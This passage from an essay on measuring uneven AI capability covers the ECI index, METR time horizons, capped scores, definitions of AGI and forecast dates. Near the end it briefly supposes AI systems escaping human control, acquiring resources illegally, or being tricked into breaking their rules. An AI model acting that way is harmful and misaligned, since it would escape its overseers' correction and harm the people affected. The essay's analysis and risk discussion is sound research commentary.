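Lewis accepts that this choice makes little difference to the overall picture. Even replacing each model's ECI value with its rank produces a similar graph, since the two correlate at about 0.97. But ranks are a bad measure of progress. If a company released a hundred slightly improved models instead of one much better one, the top rank would rise by a hundred places instead of one.

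Changes in the benchmarks are a more serious problem, because people design new ones to distinguish between the latest models. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks reasoning models do best, also multiplied around then. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about one and a half times as steep as earlier ones, so a given improvement in capability changes their scores more. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from a shift in what the index measures. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the same data.

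An early version of the index made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step feel smaller, or that there was too little data on the oldest models. Without an independent measure of the distance between models, nobody can tell whether the index or people's impressions were wrong.

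### Time horizons

Time is an attractive alternative because it has a true zero and equal units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, developed at METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

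chance of success = σ(*a*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, *a* is the steepness, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%.

The horizon measures how hard a task models can manage, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish faster than people do. A long task in METR's sense is something like fixing a complex program, where each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

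In early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By May it was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements with tasks that take people much longer. METR's original graph had shown horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update found some abilities still improving exponentially.

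METR's new tests also included work that requires judgement. Models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work, so a horizon measured mainly on software and related tasks describes only part of the capability profile.

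The figure also depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Is twice the time twice the capability?

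Lewis objects to reading time horizons as capability mainly because the steps between models would be too large. METR's later estimates put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to time, that one upgrade would have added 426 minutes' worth, more than all previous AI research combined, which Lewis considers absurd. Any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in all the earlier ones.

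A possible explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. A student who knows the times tables can answer in a second a multiplication question that a younger child has to work out, but might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student an hour. We wouldn't normally call the doctoral student hundreds of times better at maths. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, the logarithm of the time horizon is the better measure of capability, and a horizon that doubles at regular intervals means capability is rising at a constant rate.

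On that reading, the exponential graph of time horizons and the nearly straight graph of the ECI show the same history in different units. Similarly, Lewis found that the time horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes.

The length of a task depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals at tasks taken from METR's code. A "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

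Doing better on short tasks can also lower a model's 50% time horizon. When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed, its 50% horizon fell by about a quarter. This happens because the curve has a single steepness for short and long tasks. With no failures on short tasks, the best fit becomes steeper and drops below 50% sooner.

Agents' time horizons are shorter in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore had an even chance of success on tasks of roughly two or three hours, well below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for Opus 4.6. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue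 that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. But the two sets of tasks also differ in kind, since METR's have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while OpenAI's researchers rely on knowledge of their own projects that isn't in any instructions.

Money is another possible unit. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement and above which the person is the better value. METR tried this on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

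Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad, since people care about money and jobs directly. But these measures still track value rather than capability. A better model may bring in no more revenue if its users haven't learned to use it, and its price depends on competing models. One reader of Lewis's essay noted that if the trend in Anthropic's revenue continued, that revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

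### What a small gain near the ceiling can be worth

The case for diminishing returns is weakest for work with many steps that must all succeed, as in Kremer's O-ring theory. If every step has the same independent chance of success, *q*, the chance of completing all *n* steps is *qⁿ*, which falls to a half when *n* = log(0.5)/log(*q*).

| Chance of getting one step right | Steps with an even chance of finishing |
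|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising a system's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point, but the system can then probably finish tasks ten times as long. The machine's 4.5-point lead in perception in the three-unit example has about the same effect. A person has an even chance of completing 14 perception steps in a row, while the machine has the same chance of completing 138.

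Skill can compound in other ways. *Intermediate Superintelligence* considers a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long on each step. The project then takes four times as long, and large projects have many more layers of planning where small differences can multiply.

The table exaggerates the effect where people or machines can correct themselves. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes is as reliable as one that gets 99.9% right. Real failures are also less random than the formula assumes. On tasks that take a person 1.5 to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the main cause of failure, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them. The formula also implies that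 a model's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes instead of the 27 METR measured, though METR's measurements of both horizons are uncertain. Many failures seem to come from steps a model can't do at all, and making it more reliable on the easy steps doesn't prevent those.

The machine in the three-unit example has this problem whenever a job needs both of its abilities. If each stage requires one act of perception and one response to an unusual situation, the machine completes a stage 59.7% of the time. Perfect perception would raise that only to 60%, while a person succeeds about 90% of the time. The machine's lead in perception is therefore nearly worthless in this job, though it is very valuable in long work that requires only perception.

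Contests can also magnify small differences, as with Alice's 55% chance of winning a round. When the winner gets most of the reward, being slightly better than everyone else can be worth more than all the skill below that level. Two trading programs that react in five and six thousandths of a second are both so much faster than any human trader that they look equally superhuman, but the company with the faster one may still get most of the profitable trades.

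In research, there may be no nearby point at which more skill stops being useful. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Harder problems remain, so skill beyond what is needed for full marks on existing tests can still be very valuable.

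Improvement can be valuable even near the ceiling of a task. If doctors diagnose a condition correctly 98% of the time, a machine that is right 99% of the time would prevent 1,000 wrong diagnoses in every 100,000 patients. Later improvements could prevent at most another 1,000, which is the diminishing return orin had in mind, but a gain of that size would still matter to the patients affected.

### Capping superhuman scores

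The simplest way to allow for diminishing returns is to cap each score, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their ten-point limit. With a cap at human level, anything beyond that level counts for nothing. In the three-unit example, this cap reduces the machine's 99.5% in perception to 95%.

| Unit | People | Machine without a cap | Machine with a cap at human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 79.75% | 77.5% |
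| Log-odds | 1.28 | 1.24 | 0.73 |
| Odds | 19 | About 100 | About 10 |

With scores capped at the human level, all three units put the machine below people. A machine that can't score above people on any task can't have a higher average, and it can equal theirs only by matching people on every task. A capped average is therefore a reasonable measure of how much weakness remains, but it can't show whether a machine's strengths outweigh its weaknesses, because it leaves out any amount by which the machine beats people.

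Without the cap, a large enough strength can hide a disastrous weakness, especially in a unit with no upper limit, such as log-odds. A machine that was right only 10% of the time in unusual situations would have the same average log-odds as people if its perception were 99.97% accurate, even though it would be unfit to drive.

A cap is easiest to defend at the point where more skill stops being useful for a stated purpose, which need not be human level. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the examples of an assembly-line worker, who can't work faster than the line moves, and a customer support agent, who can't talk faster than the customer. Speed beyond those limits should not count. For a program that must take 700 steps without a mistake, a cap at 99% accuracy per step would be far too low, even if people only manage 95%.

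The cap also affects trends. Once a model reaches the cap on its strengths, its capped score can rise only when its weaknesses improve, so progress may appear to slow while the model is getting much better at research. An uncapped score can keep rising while a crippling weakness remains. Publishing both scores would show how much of a model's total comes from its leads over people. For the machine in the example, those leads account for 0.51 of its average log-odds of 1.24.

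## What human-level AI means for an uneven system

People use "human-level AI" and "AGI" to mean several different things, and a machine with uneven abilities meets those definitions at different times. A made-up machine shows how far apart those times can be. Its five skills are measured in z-scores, so a typical adult scores 0 on each. It starts at +2 in maths, +1 in programming, −1 in writing, −3 in planning and −4 in learning on the job, and it gains half a point a year in all five.

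| What "human-level" could mean | When the machine gets there |
|---|---|
| It matches a typical adult on average | After 2 years |
| It can replace a freelance programmer | After 2 years |
| It matches a typical adult at every skill | After 8 years |
| It can replace a project manager | After 10 years |
| It beats specialists at every skill and costs less | After more than 15 years |
| It resembles a person | Never |

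### Why the average comes before the floor

A machine's lowest score, its floor, can't be higher than its average, so the average reaches human level no later than the floor does. If all skills improve at the same rate, the delay between the two is the gap between them divided by the yearly improvement. This machine's average starts at −1 and its floor at −4, and its skills improve by 0.5 a year, so the delay is 3/0.5, or six years.

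When the machine learns on the job as well as a typical adult, it scores +6 in maths, +5 in programming, +3 in writing and +1 in planning. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about one person in a billion is that good at maths. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) makes the general point that the first machine at least as good as a person at every skill will, in practice, be much better than people at many of them, and may seem "very super-human".

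AI Impacts also considered calling a machine human-level once it could compete with a person, even if it was better at some things and worse at others. It found this hard to define usefully, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that standard even a microscope might qualify. It therefore prefers the floor, but warns that the things people predict about human-level AI may happen before any machine technically reaches it.

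The six-year delay depends on the skills improving together. Engineers could shorten it by concentrating on the weakest skill. If the machine never got better at learning on the job, it would never match a typical adult at everything, however high its average rose.

### Replacing a worker

The freelance programmer in the table needs +2 in programming and an ordinary level of writing. A permanent job might also require ordinary levels of planning and learning on the job, which the machine would take eight years to reach. The project manager needs +2 in planning, which would take the machine ten years. A machine can therefore replace some workers long before it matches a typical adult at everything, but can replace others only after that.

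Doing one of a worker's tasks is easier still. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* points out that pocket calculators could add and multiply much faster than people but did not replace accountants. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* suggests names for these stages. "Artificial focused intelligence" beats an average expert at one important task, "weak AGI" beats an average expert at all the tasks in some jobs, and AGI can do any task better than a person.

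Even "replace" is vague, because whether machines replace workers depends on price and customers' preferences as well as skill. AI Impacts imagines machines that put every hairdresser out of work by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. It also imagines a few diners who insist on human waiters, so some waiters would keep their jobs even if machines matched them.

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It concerns whether automation is feasible, not whether people have adopted it.

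This considers cost as well as capability. The invented machine needs 12 years to match specialists who score +2 at every skill. If it then cost ten times as much as they do, and its cost halved every year, it would take over three more years to become cheaper. Cost matters for predicting what will happen to jobs, but it matters less for judging whether an AI might acquire resources illegally, since one that costs billions a year to run could still do that.

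The hypothetical machine never comes to resemble a person, because the gaps between its strengths and weaknesses stay the same size. Its jaggedness index, calculated without the limit on extreme scores, is 2.28 every year. The same calculation gives about 0.75 for a typical person if people's skills correlate at 0.3.

### Which human?

The choice of person can move the date as much as the choice between average and floor.

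| Person or group | Machine matches them on average | Machine matches them at every skill |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult, 0 at everything | After 2 years | After 8 years |
| Programmer, +2 in programming and 0 elsewhere | After 2.8 years | After 8 years |
| Team with a +2 specialist for each skill | After 6 years | After 12 years |

Matching the programmer is only slightly harder than matching a typical adult, because she is ordinary at the other four skills. It is much harder to match the team, although none of its members could do so alone.

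Real test results also depend on who the AI is compared with. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, which lawyers must pass. A later analysis, described in *Superhuman?*, put GPT-4 in the 69th percentile of everyone who took the exam and the 48th percentile, about average, of those who passed.

### AGI as a floor, with the peaks reported separately

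Morris and colleagues, who devised the jaggedness index, propose defining AGI by the floor of a system's general capability and describing its strengths separately, as peaks above that floor.

Their proposal builds on *Levels of AGI*, an earlier Google DeepMind paper led by Meredith Ringel Morris. It compares general systems with people at five levels:

- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
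- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert:** at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that the paper placed the language models of its time at the Emerging level and that no system had reached Competent.

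The original paper required Competent performance at *most* cognitive tasks, which is easier to achieve than Competent performance at all of them. Suppose the median skilled adult scores +2 at each of the invented machine's five skills. The machine reaches that score at three of them, a majority, after 6 years and at all five after 12.

Morris and colleagues want a system's peaks reported as well as its floor, because reporting only the floor could leave people unprepared. A system with strong peaks in the right areas could transform parts of society long before its floor reached AGI. But they also think the floor limits how much effect the peaks can have. A system that is brilliant at maths probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to have much effect.

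### The argument that human-level AI has arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Johnson, writing for their university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describe the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

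1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means being competent in many fields (breadth) and performing strongly in them (depth). It does not require perfection, every possible skill or a human way of thinking.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, so we should judge machines in the same way.
4. The best language models can hold a human-like conversation and solve expert-level problems in several fields. They have not made revolutionary discoveries, but very few people have.
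5. If people are generally intelligent, these models are too.

For the conversation standard, Johnson mentions a test in which judges thought GPT-4.5 was human 73% of the time, much more often than they thought the real people were.

The second step corrects the common mistake of defining AGI as a system that can do almost everything a human can, without saying which human. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, highlights this step. If the standard combines the best experts in every field, no person meets it either.

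But some weaknesses are too rare among people to be excused on the grounds that nobody is perfect. After two years, the invented machine matches a typical adult on average but scores −3 in learning on the job, and only about one person in 740 scores that low.

David Duffy, a Daily Nous reader, responds by comparing language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe memory loss. He says such a condition does not stop someone from being generally intelligent. That seems right, but a person with severe amnesia could not do most jobs that a typical adult can do. The *Nature* argument could therefore be right that models have general intelligence without showing that they match people in the sense that matters for employment. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the argument slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

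Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed that the list of tasks also changes. Chen and his co-authors first set the standard as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do. They answer critics who object that AI has no body by saying that requiring one is a human-centred bias, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Story responds that controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks people do. Leaving it out may be reasonable, but it makes the standard easier for a language model to meet.

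Duraisamy avoids some of this by using separate terms. He thinks "jagged" general intelligence, which performs at expert level on many tasks and fails at others, has arrived, but AGI without that qualification has not.

### Disagreements about facts and about rules

Some critics reply that models lack necessary abilities. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* article, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that language models have no lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and rely on people to set up and correct their work. New results can overturn these claims, and models have become better at long tasks since the paper appeared. The three critics also play down AI's proofs of open mathematical problems as mostly the recombination of known techniques.

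In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, Lee describes a gap that may last longer. ChatGPT recognised his writing from nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay because it had absorbed his style during training. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it is much worse at learning the style of a writer it wasn't trained on. Lee argues that scientists constantly form hunches from their own experiments, and that AI agents have no reliable way to do this.

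Other objections would apply whatever the test results were. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In one study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but stayed confident when the evidence was thin, while people became more cautious. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, gives the extreme case of an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible message. Its conversation would be perfect, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

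In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that next-word prediction already explains what models do, so there is no need to infer intelligence. But a complete account of how brain cells work would not show that people lack intelligence, so knowing how a model works does not by itself settle whether it is intelligent. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that AGI is impossible whatever the benchmark results.

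| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Can AI agents do good open-ended research? | Experiments with current agents |
| Can a model keep learning from months of work? | Experiments lasting months |
| Must AGI match people at every skill? | A choice of rule |
| Should we compare AI with one person or with experts in every field? | A choice of rule |
| Does good work count if the process behind it is unlike a person's? | A choice of rule |

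Someone who wants to know whether a machine understands what it writes has to consider the last question, but a company that wants to automate its accounts can ignore it.

### Work that is hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They base this empirical claim partly on an experiment.

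In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

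The agents did all the engineering without help, but made little progress on the questions. The human reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed promising ideas, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. Their own AI reviewers rejected the papers in every round of revision and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

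Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since.

OpenAI's figures also complicate the division between checkable and open-ended work. Between August and October 2026, its agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Code is usually easier to check than a written message, so agents' success must depend on more than ease of checking.

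### What the forecasts are forecasting

A forecaster who expected AI to progress exactly as the invented machine does, starting in 2026, could truthfully give 2028, 2034 or 2038 as the date of human-level AI, depending on what they meant by the term. Real forecasters also differ in what they mean by it, as well as in how fast they expect AI to improve.

In a 2023 survey of computer scientists, the average expected date for machines that beat people at every task was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027, according to One Useful Thing. The survey also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The 69-year difference therefore cannot come from a real gap between the milestones. The wording of a question can change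 people's answers even when the standard is almost the same.

Prediction markets and forecasting sites need questions that someone can settle, so they often use a checklist. A long-running Metaculus question requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, solve programming problems, and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects. On the exam, the system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. A system meets such a checklist only when it can do the last remaining item, so a delay in robotics could postpone that date by years even if AI had already automated most office work.

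The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, defines its milestones by what AI could replace:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

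The last of these is close to a floor, set at the level of the best experts. The first two allow strengths to make up for weaknesses. Suppose a human team runs 10 experiments a month and 40% are worthwhile, giving 4 useful results. An AI runs 100, of which 10% are worthwhile, giving 10 useful results. The company would choose the AI, although the AI's judgement is a quarter as good. If a shortage of computing power limited both to 10 experiments a month, the AI would get only 1 useful result and the company would choose the people.

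If the people chose the experiments and the AI ran them, 100 experiments would give 40 useful results. Passing the researcher milestone therefore doesn't mean a company should get rid of its researchers.

Comparing dates from the same forecast removes some of the other differences between forecasts. In the project's December 2025 model, the central date for automated coding was May 2031. The central date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, was July 2034, just over three years later. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) gives both dates.

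New evidence has also moved the forecast dates by years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), all the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The forecast dates for the two milestones are now closer together because automated researchers would speed up the work that leads to the second. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the dates are moving in the right direction but puts the chance of the first milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

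The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The estimate measures progress by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the public, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If Kapoor and colleagues are right about open-ended work, those scores could keep rising quickly while the judgement needed to choose experiments improves more slowly. The date of the researcher milestone depends heavily on that judgement, though a large enough speed advantage could partly make up for weaker judgement.

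### Consequences that depend on particular skills

Some effects of AI require only a few skills, so they can come before or after AI matches a typical adult on average. Suppose a criminal needs a machine that scores +1.5 in programming to find flaws in software. The invented machine reaches that score after one year, a year before it matches a typical adult on average. If automating AI research requires +3 in maths, +3 in programming and ordinary planning ability, the machine can do it after six years. That is four years after it matches a typical adult on average, but two years before it does so at every skill.

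Misuse can happen early because a criminal can supply whatever the machine lacks, such as a plan. To carry out an attack alone, the machine would need to be good enough at more of the skills involved. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems may be less likely to escape human control because they depend on people to make up for their weaknesses. But they warn that a system with great technical skill and little common sense could cause accidents.

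A weakness can be part of the danger too. A model that is good at hacking and easy to trick into breaking its rules poses a different risk from one that is persuasive but often wrong. Raising either model's average ability could make it safer or more dangerous, depending on which skill improved.

The effects on jobs may also depend on how evenly a system's abilities are spread. Morris and colleagues expect uneven systems mostly to help workers. An even system might have little effect while people were still cheaper or better, then replace many of them quickly. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He, Kapoor and Bommasani argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does.

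AI research could speed up well before AI automates it. Engineering takes up much of researchers' time, so models that write code well can help even if their research ideas are poor. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could already do all of the engineering for a research paper, but still needed someone to tell them which experiments were worth running.
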